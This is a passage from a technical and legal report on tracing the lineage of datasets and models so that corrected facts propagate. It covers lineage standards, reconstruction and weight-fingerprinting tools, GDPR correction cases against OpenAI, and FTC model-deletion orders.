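Researchers still use MS-Celeb-1M through datasets derived from it. The original contained about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, and other researchers released cleaned versions under new names, including MS1MV2 and MS1MV3. *MSConv* (2025) trained a face recognition model on MS1MV3, which has 5.1 million of the photographs, and described the dataset as widely used. In October 2026, *How Private is Private?* drew on MS1MV2 for a new benchmark, while acknowledging the criticism of how Microsoft had collected the original dataset.

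The cleaned versions also contain errors. *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024) found that MS1MV2 sometimes splits one person's photographs across several folders, as if they showed different people. When a lab corrects its own copy, other copies keep the errors, and the makers of a withdrawn original are unlikely to issue a new version.

A face dataset's list of names can stay in use longer than its photographs. WebFace42M, a newer dataset of 42 million face images, takes part of its list of people from a version of MS-Celeb-1M. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) used a face-matching program that flagged 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 as also present in WebFace42M. The true share may be lower, because the team confirmed only 69.2% of matches when they checked 100 of the program's matches for another dataset by hand.

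Ciston (2025) suggests that researchers keep using datasets with known problems because they are easy to get or already standard in their field. Many may also not know that a dataset has been withdrawn. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that there is no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset, and that makers often don't explain the withdrawal or tell people to stop using the data. Papers with Code put a warning on its page for Tiny Images. Such a warning reaches people who look up a dataset by its original name, but someone who downloads MS1MV3 has no reason to look up MS-Celeb-1M.

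## Lineage records and tools, and what audits of them show

Most of the remedies described so far depend on a list of everything that came from the corrected source. Developers can record this lineage as they build each artifact. If they don't, an auditor can try to reconstruct it from documents, model weights or a model's answers.

### What lineage standards record

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes lineage in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is an artifact such as a document or dataset. An activity is a step that uses or generates entities, and an agent is the person, organisation or program responsible for it. The company in Lille could record in PROV that a splitting program used the Senate copy and generated a chunk. PROV can also record that one document is a revision of another, or that an entity became invalid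 at a certain time.

PROV records derivation separately from what a program reads and writes. If a program reads the directive and a price list and writes two files, it does not follow that both files derive from the directive. Whoever keeps the records has to state which file came from which document.

OpenLineage, an open standard for data pipelines, is coarser. Each time a job runs, the pipeline sends an event that names the job, the run and the datasets the job read and wrote. Optional fields called facets can add a dataset's version or which input columns went into each output column. A column-level link might show that the answer column in the company's practice questions came from the text column in its chunks, but not which chunk a particular question came from.

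Dataset cards and model cards describe an artifact for people who may want to use it. On Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models, a card can also name the model's parent. The Linux Foundation has proposed AI bills of materials, which track an AI product's direct dependencies, as software makers already do for code (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, *Model Maps*, 2026). *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) notes that few developers have adopted them and that the information they require is often missing. Even with a complete bill of materials, the company would learn only that its base model had used a certain web collection, not that the collection contained the Senate copy.

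### From one corrected document to every affected artifact

Suppose the company's library contains 120 documents, which a program split into 1,500 chunks. The fine-tuned model wrote four practice questions from each chunk, or 6,000 in all. Twelve of the chunks came from the Senate copy, and Article 9 is in chunk 17.

To find everything that needs action, a program starts with the corrected source s and repeatedly adds whatever came from the artifacts it has already found:

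A₀ = {s}, and Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ plus every artifact with an input in Aₖ.

The program stops when a round adds nothing new. The first round adds the 12 chunks. The program can then compare the old text with the corrected text and drop the 11 chunks that have not changed, which leaves only chunk 17. The second round starts from chunk 17 and adds an embedding, a cached answer, four practice questions and the fine-tuned model.

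The third round reaches the student, but also the other 5,996 practice questions and every other cached answer, because the fine-tuned model wrote them all. Including them is defensible, since a model with the error in its weights could have repeated it in any of them, but a list this broad is not much use. The query would be more useful if each link also recorded how the input contributed. The program could then treat a question written from chunk 17 differently from one that is linked only because the same model wrote it.

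| Artifact | Recorded inputs | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk 17 | Senate copy | Replace |
| Embedding 17 | Chunk 17 | Compute again |
| Cached answer 204 | Chunk 17, fine-tuned model | Remove |
| Questions 65 to 68 | Chunk 17, fine-tuned model | Generate again |
| The other 5,996 questions | Other chunks, fine-tuned model | Search for the error |
| Fine-tuned model | Base model, all 1,500 chunks | Test, then edit or retrain |
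| Student | All 6,000 questions, fine-tuned model | Test, then train again |

With only a dataset-level link, the company would know that the practice questions came from the library, but it would have to inspect or regenerate all 6,000. Linking each question to its source document would narrow this to 48 questions, and linking each to its source chunk would narrow it to four.

The query also needs a starting point, so someone has to link the corrigendum to the Senate copy, as with the answer caches. The trade handbook needs its own entry.

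### Keeping the seed with every synthetic row

A tool can save row-level links while it generates data. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes one that NVIDIA uses to produce training data for its own models. The user defines the dataset column by column. Some columns contain seeds, such as passages from documents, and others contain text that a model writes from a prompt. The prompt refers to other columns by name, and these references determine the order in which the tool generates the columns.

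The references also serve as lineage records. If each row has a column for its document and chunk, the company can find questions 65 to 68 with a simple filter. A saved configuration contains the prompts, the model settings and a short name for each model's role, linked to a particular model. The tool can also save a trace of the messages and tool calls that produced a row.

None of this helps if the seed column is lost when someone exports the finished dataset. Greco and colleagues advise designers to decide in advance which seed fields to keep when the dataset is exported. Their work on long documents produced about 11.4 million question-answer pairs, and each pair had to keep its document and page identifiers throughout generation and filtering.

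Regenerating a row will not reproduce the old one with a single fact changed. A provider can update a hosted model without changing the model's name, and the tool's quality checks may reject the new row. In one project, the checks kept 96,500 of 300,000 database queries. At that rate, the company would need to generate about 12 candidates to replace its four questions. The rebuild standard allows regenerated rows to differ from the originals.

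### When identifiers do not match

Lineage records can be complete and still point to the wrong items. Podstawski (2026) examined HuggingBench, a benchmark for programs that recommend models and datasets on Hugging Face, in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*. The benchmark includes four graphs of facts about these models and datasets, including lineage facts such as which model is a fine-tuned version of which. In three of the graphs, items are numbered differently than in the benchmark's main files, but the recommendation programs treat the numbers as matching.

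The model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, for example, is number 17166 in the main files but 366541 in one of the graphs. The programs therefore looked up 17166 in that graph and assigned the model the facts about an unrelated web application. In two of the graphs, none of the 767,927 references reached the right item. The files had passed 34 checks, including that every number was unique and within range. Comparing the names revealed the error in seconds, and every method that used the graphs did better after Podstawski corrected them.

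The company could make the same mistake when it re-indexes its library. If an added paragraph shifts the numbering, chunk 17 may become a provision on night work, and the query would send the correction to questions about night work. Storing a hash of each chunk's text beside its number would reveal the mismatch.

### How much lineage people record

On Hugging Face, the field for a model's parent is optional, and the platform does not verify it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of the models there have no documented parent. Some of these may have been trained from scratch and so have no parent, which means the share with missing records is probably lower than the measured figure.

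Records for datasets are sparser. For *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, of which only 308 named their datasets. They had a language model read the descriptions of the underlying models, checked its answers by hand, and identified 2,406 datasets. They could trace only 68 of these (2.8%) to another dataset. The other 97% may not all be original, because the researchers had to rely on what users had written. Software libraries were much easier to trace, since applications list them in a standard file.

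Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their own software. Only 27.9% of the producers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. The table shows which obstacles respondents chose from a list.

| Obstacle | Producers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered over several platforms | 54.0% | 42.1% |
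| Creators did not document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping adaptations | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| No clear link from a model to its sources | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format | 34.0% | 27.4% |
| Inconsistent names | 26.0% | 23.2% |

Secrecy was a minor reason for incomplete documentation. About 64% of producers said time pressure often or always prevented them from documenting a model fully, while about 13% said the same of proprietary datasets. This suggests that a tool that records lineage automatically could close much of the documentation gap. However, only about 7% of invited producers and 5% of invited users took part, and people who keep their data secret may be less willing to answer surveys.

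When respondents learned of a flaw in a parent model, they relied more on testing their own model's behaviour than on tracing its dependencies. Testing works for a factual correction if they know which questions to ask, but someone who has never heard of the corrigendum has no reason to ask about Article 9(b).

### Reconstructing lineage from documents

Much of the missing lineage exists in papers, blog posts and code, but not in a form that a program can query. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used language models to extract it for datasets used after pretraining. For each dataset, their program:

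1. confirms that the dataset exists on Hugging Face and finds its release date;
2. collects its documentation, including linked papers, blogs and code repositories;
3. lists the datasets that went into it, with the kind of use, the supporting text and a confidence score;
4. merges duplicate names, removes impossible links (such as a source newer than the dataset built from it) and adds each new source to the queue.

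Starting from 83 widely used datasets, the program found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. People checked the links that had low confidence scores.

| Subject | Datasets | Average depth | No earlier source traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 | 2.92 | 38.4% |
| Science | 44 | 2.82 | 47.7% |
| Code | 98 | 2.12 | 43.9% |
| General | 285 | 1.05 | 68.4% |

The counts add up to more than 430, presumably because some datasets cover several subjects. Depth is roughly the number of generations of earlier datasets behind each one. Mathematics datasets have more ancestors because developers keep rewriting and extending the same few collections, such as GSM8K, the set of school problems whose wrong answers later benchmarks copied. The last column includes datasets from before 2020, where the program stops searching. Even so, it found a source for about 62% of the mathematics datasets,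 compared with 2.8% in the audit by Ma and colleagues. Part of the difference must come from the program reading papers and code as well as short descriptions, and part from it starting with popular datasets, which tend to be better documented.

The dataset Caco-1.3M contains 37.95% of the problems in the benchmark Omni-MATH, although its documentation never names Omni-MATH as a source. The problems came from two other datasets, which contain 79.48% and 57.97% of the benchmark. Li and colleagues present this as a problem for testing, since a model trained on Caco-1.3M has already been trained on many of the test questions. It is also a problem for corrections, because if the makers of Omni-MATH corrected an answer, the makers of Caco-1.3M would have no reason to think the correction affected their dataset.

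A dataset can also contain the same error from two sources. In open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the examples are redundant copies because its makers combined a dataset with a larger one that already contained it. Correcting an error in the smaller dataset would leave the same error in the larger one.

The graph shows which datasets to search, but finding the affected rows still requires comparing the datasets' contents. The graph also omits any source that a dataset's makers did not disclose. The same laboratory offers an interactive map of dataset lineage on its platform, *OpenDataArena* (2025).

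### Mapping the ancestors of a model

Language models are built on other models as well as datasets. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) present ModSleuth, a program they built to trace both through official documents. It found 1,060 dependencies behind four model releases, in chains of up to eight steps, including some dependencies the developers hadn't known about. If the developer at each of eight steps passed on a correction 80% of the time, it would reach the end of the chain only about 17% of the time.

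The hardest part was deciding what a name refers to. A paper may mention "Olmo 3 32B" when several models fit that description, or "OLMoE-1B-7B" when there is one version from September 2024 and another from January 2025. ModSleuth attaches each link to the most specific name that the evidence supports. This matters for corrections because the September version might contain an error that the January version does not.

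Hong and colleagues mapped 15 model families by hand, using one document per artifact. They recorded 1,161 artifacts, up to nine steps from the final model, and 2,778 dependencies. The largest map, for OLMo 3, has 681 artifacts. When a second person classified a sample of 285 dependencies, the two agreed closely (a kappa of 0.884, where 1 is perfect agreement). These totals are not comparable with ModSleuth's, because Hong and colleagues stopped tracing whenever they reached a website or another general-purpose model.

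They sort dependencies into 13 types, which call for different responses to a correction. A model that wrote training data may have written the error into it. A model that only filtered the data can let a stale page through. When a benchmark answer is corrected, the model needs new scores but can stay as it is.

Every map except the one for Alpaca, which is the oldest and smallest, contains dependencies on sources that the developers did not name. The share of such dependencies is higher for models with secret weights. Some links are accidental. Hong and colleagues report that an early version of Anthropic's Claude 4 repeated Claude 3's hallucinations because Anthropic had unknowingly collected web pages containing Claude 3's output for training. The developers could not have documented that link in advance, because they discovered it only from the model's behaviour.

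### Finding a parent from the weights

When documentation is missing, a model's weights can show which model it was fine-tuned from, because fine-tuning changes them only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, uses this by reading small blocks of weights from each model. The blocks' positions depend only on the size and role of each weight table, so the tool samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape. It downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full model's 15 gigabytes or so.

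The tool then computes the cosine similarity of the two samples. In one example, a compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool also compares the tables' singular values, some smaller lists of numbers, and how much the weights vary from layer to layer. It combines these measures into a probability. If the probability is at least 90%, the tool names a parent; otherwise, it reports that the evidence is inconclusive or absent.

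In a test with 13 models and eight possible parents, the tool ranked the right parent first every time and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. With so few cases, the true success rate could be as low as about 80% and the false alarm rate as high as almost 3%, even if the cases were independent. The tool also found no match for a model whose makers had added layers to its parent.

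The 107 comparisons exclude wrong parents from the right family, such as version 0.3 of a Mistral model instead of version 0.1. That makes sense for a tool designed to settle disputes about copying, because the versions are related. But for tracing corrections, the difference between versions matters most. Editing one fact changes the weights so little that the corrected and old base models would look almost identical. An auditor could use the fingerprint to identify which family the company's model belongs to, but asking the model about Article 9(b) would be a better test of whether it has the correction.

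Fingerprints can also recover the recipe of a merged model, one that someone made by averaging the weights of several others. If the parents are P₁, P₂ and so on, the merged model is

M = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + …,

where the shares α add up to 1. The sampled weights follow the same formula, so the tool can estimate the shares by least squares. For one merge with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it found 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It needs a list of possible parents to do this.

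By the same formula, if a developer corrects P₁ to P₁′ and repeats the merge, the merged model changes by α₁(P₁′ − P₁). With α₁ = 0.36, the merged model receives only 36% of the edit. The other two parents still contribute the old fact, so the merged model could easily keep answering "one year".

### Finding out which model came first

Similarity alone does not show which of two models is the parent, and this matters because a correction made in a child does not flow back to its parent. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) determine the direction using a third model from the same family. In a simplified example with two weights, the parent is at (0, 0), and fine-tuning has moved one child to (1, 0) and another child, the third model, to (0, 1). Seen from the parent, the two children are 90 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0. Seen from the first child, the parent and the other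 child are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71. The method identifies the model with the lower cosine as the parent.

Let ρ be the cosine between the two children's changes, and λ the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the second's. The rule works when ρ is less than λ/2. It gave the right answer in 95.3% of decisions on 176 models from 16 families, judged against the models' own documentation. A single edited fact would be a harder case. If the edit moved the weights a hundredth as far as the other model's fine-tuning did, a cosine of only 0.005 would break the rule.

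The rule also requires someone to know that the models are related. The paper reports that an earlier test, which needs only the models' outputs, had 99.32% precision and 91.25% recall on the same collection. This means the test found 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

### Using probabilities instead of weights

Some companies offer a model only through an online service, so nobody outside can read its weights. If the service returns probabilities, an auditor can use them to look for traces of training. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, start from the fact that fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of the right answers to that task, and that later models inherit much of this rise. For a possible parent f, a model m and a task τ, they measure

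δ_τ(f → m) = the average of S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y),

where S is a model's average log-probability per token for answer y to question x. If f is the parent, only the task used to turn f into m should show a rise. They therefore sort the differences from largest to smallest and compute

score = δ₍₁₎ − max(δ₍₂₎, |δ_min|).

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics, raising its mathematics score by 0.5, and then fine-tunes the result on translation, raising its translation score by 0.4. The final model differs from the mathematics model by 0 and 0.4, so the mathematics model scores 0.4 as a possible parent. The final model differs from the base by 0.5 and 0.4, both positive, so the base scores only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The method correctly chooses the mathematics model because it has the higher score.

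On 25 small family trees, the method found the right parent 74.0% of the time when it used examples from the fine-tuning data, and 55.8% of the time with new examples of the same tasks. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in most of these trees. The auditor also has to know the root of the tree, every model in it and every task, which is rarely possible on a public platform. Ogawa and colleagues note that a direct comparison of the weights connected the right models in every tree but didn't show which model was the parent, so the probabilities are mainly useful when the weights are unavailable.

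### Why distilled students are harder to trace

Bin Adil and Aamir state that no method that compares weights can detect distillation, because a student does not start from its teacher's weights. An auditor who scanned the company's small model with such a method would at best identify the model that the student started from, not the stale teacher.

Probabilities only partly solve the problem. The student would probably assign high probabilities to the 6,000 practice questions because it trained on them, but so would any other model trained on the same file, including one with a different teacher for its remaining data. Ogawa and colleagues count only fine-tuning as descent, and the 160 related pairs in the output test were base models and their fine-tuned versions, so neither error rate applies to students.

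Documents are also less reliable for tracing distillation. Hong and colleagues recorded distillation only where developers used that word, but many developers train on another model's answers and call it synthetic data. Apple reported that it distilled its model for phones from a larger one but did not name the teacher. Lineage recorded during training may be the only dependable kind for a student model. For the company, that means recording which chunk each practice question came from and which model wrote the question.

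### Tracing an answer to training text

An auditor can also start from a wrong answer and look for its source in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for doing this with the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) for passages that match the answer word for word.

The search is fast because the developers have sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The program looks up the words that begin at each point in the answer and measures how far the match continues. It keeps the longest matches, favours those made of rare words and shows up to 10 documents for each. The process took 4.46 seconds on average for answers of about 450 tokens.

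The tool might not find the Senate copy. It keeps only 23 matches from a 450-token answer, and other passages would probably displace "at least one year" because its words are so common. If more than 10 documents contain a passage, the tool shows 10 at random, so the user may not see every stale copy. The derived answer about March 2026 might match nothing relevant.

Small changes in wording also break the matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on seven-token snippets, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than another method on a measure of how high the true source ranks, because each new name split the text into short pieces that many files share.

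Even a perfect match does not prove that the model learned the answer from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the results as causes, and point out that influence functions, which do estimate causes, take too much computation for trillions of tokens. A developer who already knows about a correction could also use the same index to search the training data for "au moins un an". The search would find every exact copy, including the one on the Senate website, along with many unrelated laws that correctly require one year.

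## Legal cases on correcting data and the models built from it

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can demand the correction of a false statement about them, and whoever corrects it must usually tell others who received the data. This right does not extend to Article 9(b) in the company's assistant, because a retention period is not personal data. Most of the European cases below concern OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. None has yet led to a final decision on how a company must correct a fact in a model.

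### The right to a correction and the duty to pass it on

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. The controller, meaning the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must make the correction. Article 19 then requires the controller to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data about the correction, unless this proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort. If the person whose data was corrected asks, the controller must also say who those recipients are.

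Suppose a commercial directory wrongly lists a transport manager as disqualified, and the company in Lille has bought a copy for its library. If the manager asks the publisher for a correction, Article 16 requires the publisher to change the entry, and Article 19 requires it to tell the company.

Article 19 requires only a notice. The company's own duty to act comes from the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), which requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The manager can also ask the company to correct the data under Article 16.

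### Who counts as a recipient

The GDPR defines a recipient as a person, public authority or other body to which a controller discloses personal data. A model is none of these, so the Article 19 duty to pass on corrections applies when data moves between organisations, not when it moves between artifacts. The table applies the definition to the example.

| Where the wrong entry went | Recipient? | Who may have to correct it |
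|---|---|---|
| The company that bought the directory | Yes | The company |
| The company's chunks, embeddings, cached answers and models | No, the company controls them itself | The company |
| Another firm that downloads the fine-tuned model | Only if the model contains personal data | The other firm |
| A haulier that received the wrong answer | Probably | The haulier, if it kept the answer |

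The third row depends on whether the model is anonymous. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, when an AI model counts as anonymous. This was one of the questions that led to *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). A firm that downloads a truly anonymous model receives no personal data, so nobody has to send it a correction.

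Web scraping makes Article 19 harder to apply. A publisher may not know who has copied its pages, and could reasonably argue that it cannot notify them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted for public consultation in July, covers developers who train on a dataset that someone else scraped. In that case, the scraper and the developer are in principle each responsible for their own processing, and the scraper is not responsible for the developer's re-use. But the scraper has disclosed the data to the developer, so it would presumably have to pass on any correction it makes.

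The draft also describes it as good practice for developers to publish a searchable list of the pages they scraped, with the dates, and a link to whoever supplied any ready-made dataset. The transport manager could then find developers that had copied the directory, even if its publisher could not.

Another obstacle is Article 11 of the GDPR. If a controller does not need to identify people for its purposes, it does not have to comply with Articles 15 to 20 until a person supplies information that identifies them. Those articles include the right to a correction and the duty to pass it on.

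Searching training data for a person's identifier may not find much, as a Dutch complaint about OpenAI illustrates. In June 2023, the complainant asked for a copy of all their personal data used in training. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data had no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about someone. OpenAI searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing.

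OpenAI also promised to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs. Such a filter would not change existing models, and it would be a poor way to correct an error because, even if it worked perfectly, it would remove the corrected statement along with the wrong one. The complainant did not answer the regulator's last message, so the regulator treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn. It made no finding on whether OpenAI's answer satisfied the law.

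### A wrong birth date

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed a complaint with the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the man had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, but OpenAI refused, arguing that correction was not possible. It said it could block data when a prompt contained his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

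The complaint seeks an investigation into how OpenAI ensures accuracy, an order that OpenAI answer the man's request for access to his data and comply with the GDPR, and a fine. The Austrian authority first tried to arrange a settlement. In September 2024 it decided that the case was not for Austria alone to handle, and in January 2025 the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit, according to the case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still showed the complaint as pending two years and five months after filing.

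Łukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, had made a similar complaint in Poland in 2023. He asked the Polish authority to make OpenAI honour his right to access his data and his right under Article 16 to have it corrected.

### An invented criminal record

The second noyb complaint began when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number of sons. Holmen contacted OpenAI and received what noyb (2025) calls a template answer.

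The complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, relies on the accuracy principle rather than Article 16. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggests a fine. Under one heading, it asks that OpenAI notify "all the recipients of the output" of the restriction, but the text below does not explain how OpenAI would find them.

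By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had released a model that could search the web. The complaint concedes that this might make the story less likely to recur, although the original conversation still existed. The Irish regulator has led the case since June 2025, and noyb listed it as pending 20 months after filing.

Both complaints are based on the premise that ChatGPT fabricated the statements. Neither identifies a source that was wrong and later corrected, so they provide limited evidence about how corrections spread. In the notation of the rebuild standard, if no training document contains the error, S′ is the same as S. Rebuilding the model would only repeat the original training, and the new model could generate the same false statements. To fix such an error, a developer has to add the missing information or get the model to answer "I don't know."

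There is also disagreement about when the GDPR covers an invented statement. In an October 2026 analysis, *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen writes that coverage depends on whether the output appears fictional or factual. ChatGPT presented the story about Holmen as fact and used his full name, so his should be one of the easier cases.

### What the European Data Protection Board expects

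The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, set up in 2023, published its preliminary views in May 2024. OpenAI had warned users that answers could be wrong, and the taskforce agreed that such measures help people avoid misreading the answers. But it found the measures "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

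Under the 2026 draft, the accuracy principle explicitly applies to output as well as data collection. If a developer expects a model to produce personal data once it is on the market, that output should comply with the principle. The EDPB recommends that developers reduce errors by scraping official and well-maintained sources, recording when they collected each item, and checking random samples before training. A developer could later use the recorded dates to find pages it had copied before a correction.

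None of these steps corrects a model that has already learned an error. The draft acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) welcomes this acknowledgement but objects that the draft's requirements do not always reflect it. The EDPB could answer, as noyb argues in the birth-date case, that a company still has a legal duty even if it chose a technology that makes the duty hard to fulfil.

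### Whether blocking an answer is enough

In the birth-date case, OpenAI offered an output filter, which stops ChatGPT from giving certain information without changing the model. A practical argument for accepting the filter is that it works immediately, while knowledge editing is unreliable. A legal argument is that Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR allows a controller to erase inaccurate data instead of correcting it, and if regulators judge accuracy by output, a false statement that is blocked no longer counts as inaccurate.

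The EDPB itself relies on filters for special categories of data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or political opinions. When such data appears in a model's output, the developer should immediately prevent it from appearing again, for example with a stronger filter, and consider unlearning in the longer term. But this passage is about keeping protected information out of the output, which is a deletion problem. A date of birth is not in a special category, and Article 10 covers criminal convictions separately. The passage therefore does not settle either noyb complaint.

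noyb's objection is that Article 16 promises a correction. The man wanted ChatGPT to give the right date or say that it did not know, and a block on his name would also have removed every true statement about him. That is a real loss for a public figure, and other people with the same name could lose their information too. In the taskforce's report, as quoted in GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, OpenAI "suggests users to shift from rectification to erasure" when correction is not technically feasible. This gives the person a different remedy from the one they asked for.

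The disagreement depends partly on whether the model's weights contain personal data or only its answers do. If the weights contain a wrong birth date as personal data, a filter hides the error without correcting it. If only the answers are personal data, preventing the wrong answer may be enough, at least as a form of erasure, but a student model trained on unfiltered output could still learn the error.

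Developers now have alternatives to the two options OpenAI described, which were giving the wrong date or no information at all. A list of corrections like SERAC's, or a web search that finds a reliable page, can supply the right date without changing the model's weights. In practice, that would give the man what he asked for. It would fail the rebuild standard, but the GDPR does not set that standard, and a regulator that judges by output might well accept it.

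### The Italian decision

By March 2026, only one European authority, Italy's Garante, had reached a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. Chiara (2025) lists the accuracy principle among the provisions the Garante found OpenAI had violated, but the fine and campaign would not in themselves have corrected a statement about anyone.

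The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 at OpenAI's request and published its full reasons in May. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, citing the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, explains that the court decided the case on one point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The Garante's finding on accuracy therefore has no legal force, but the court did not reject its reasoning.

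Regulatory pressure has had some effect without a final ruling. Within weeks of the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training. The opt-out keeps data out of future models but, like the promise to the Dutch complainant, does not correct existing ones.

### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to destroy models built from data they obtained or used improperly. The three orders described here bind the companies, but they came from settlements, so no court ruled on whether the FTC's allegations were true.

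The best known is the 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. It had also used photos from the app to develop face-recognition technology. The order followed the data through three kinds of artifact:

| What Everalbum had to delete | Deadline |
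|---|---|
| Photos and videos from deactivated accounts | 30 days |
| Face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to them | 90 days |
| Models and algorithms developed wholly or partly with Ever users' biometric information | 90 days |

For each step, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had completed the deletion. The oath gives a company a strong reason to be truthful, but it is not a technical test. Its reliability depends on the company's own lineage records, because managers can only swear to the deletion of models they know about. A model distilled from a deleted one would be a difficult case, since its developers might never have used the photos directly.

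In 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app for children. The companies had to delete data they had illegally collected from children under 13, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to a dispute about accuracy. The FTC alleged that the chain's face-recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters or troublemakers. Rite Aid had to delete the images it collected and any algorithms or other products built from them, and direct third parties to do the same. The requirement to direct third parties resembles the duty in Article 19, except that it passes on a deletion and expressly includes what the third parties had built.

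Deleting a whole model avoids the main technical problems of correction because it removes every trace of the error in that model. But the company also loses everything else the model could do, which would be hard to justify just to correct one birth date.

European authorities may have a similar power. According to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary of the opinion by the law firm CMS, they might order a developer to erase all or part of a dataset, or to retrain a model, if the model's development breached Article 5 or 6 of the GDPR. Article 5 includes the accuracy principle, so a serious failure to check training data could in theory lead to such an order. Retraining on corrected data would come closer to the rebuild standard than anything noyb has requested.
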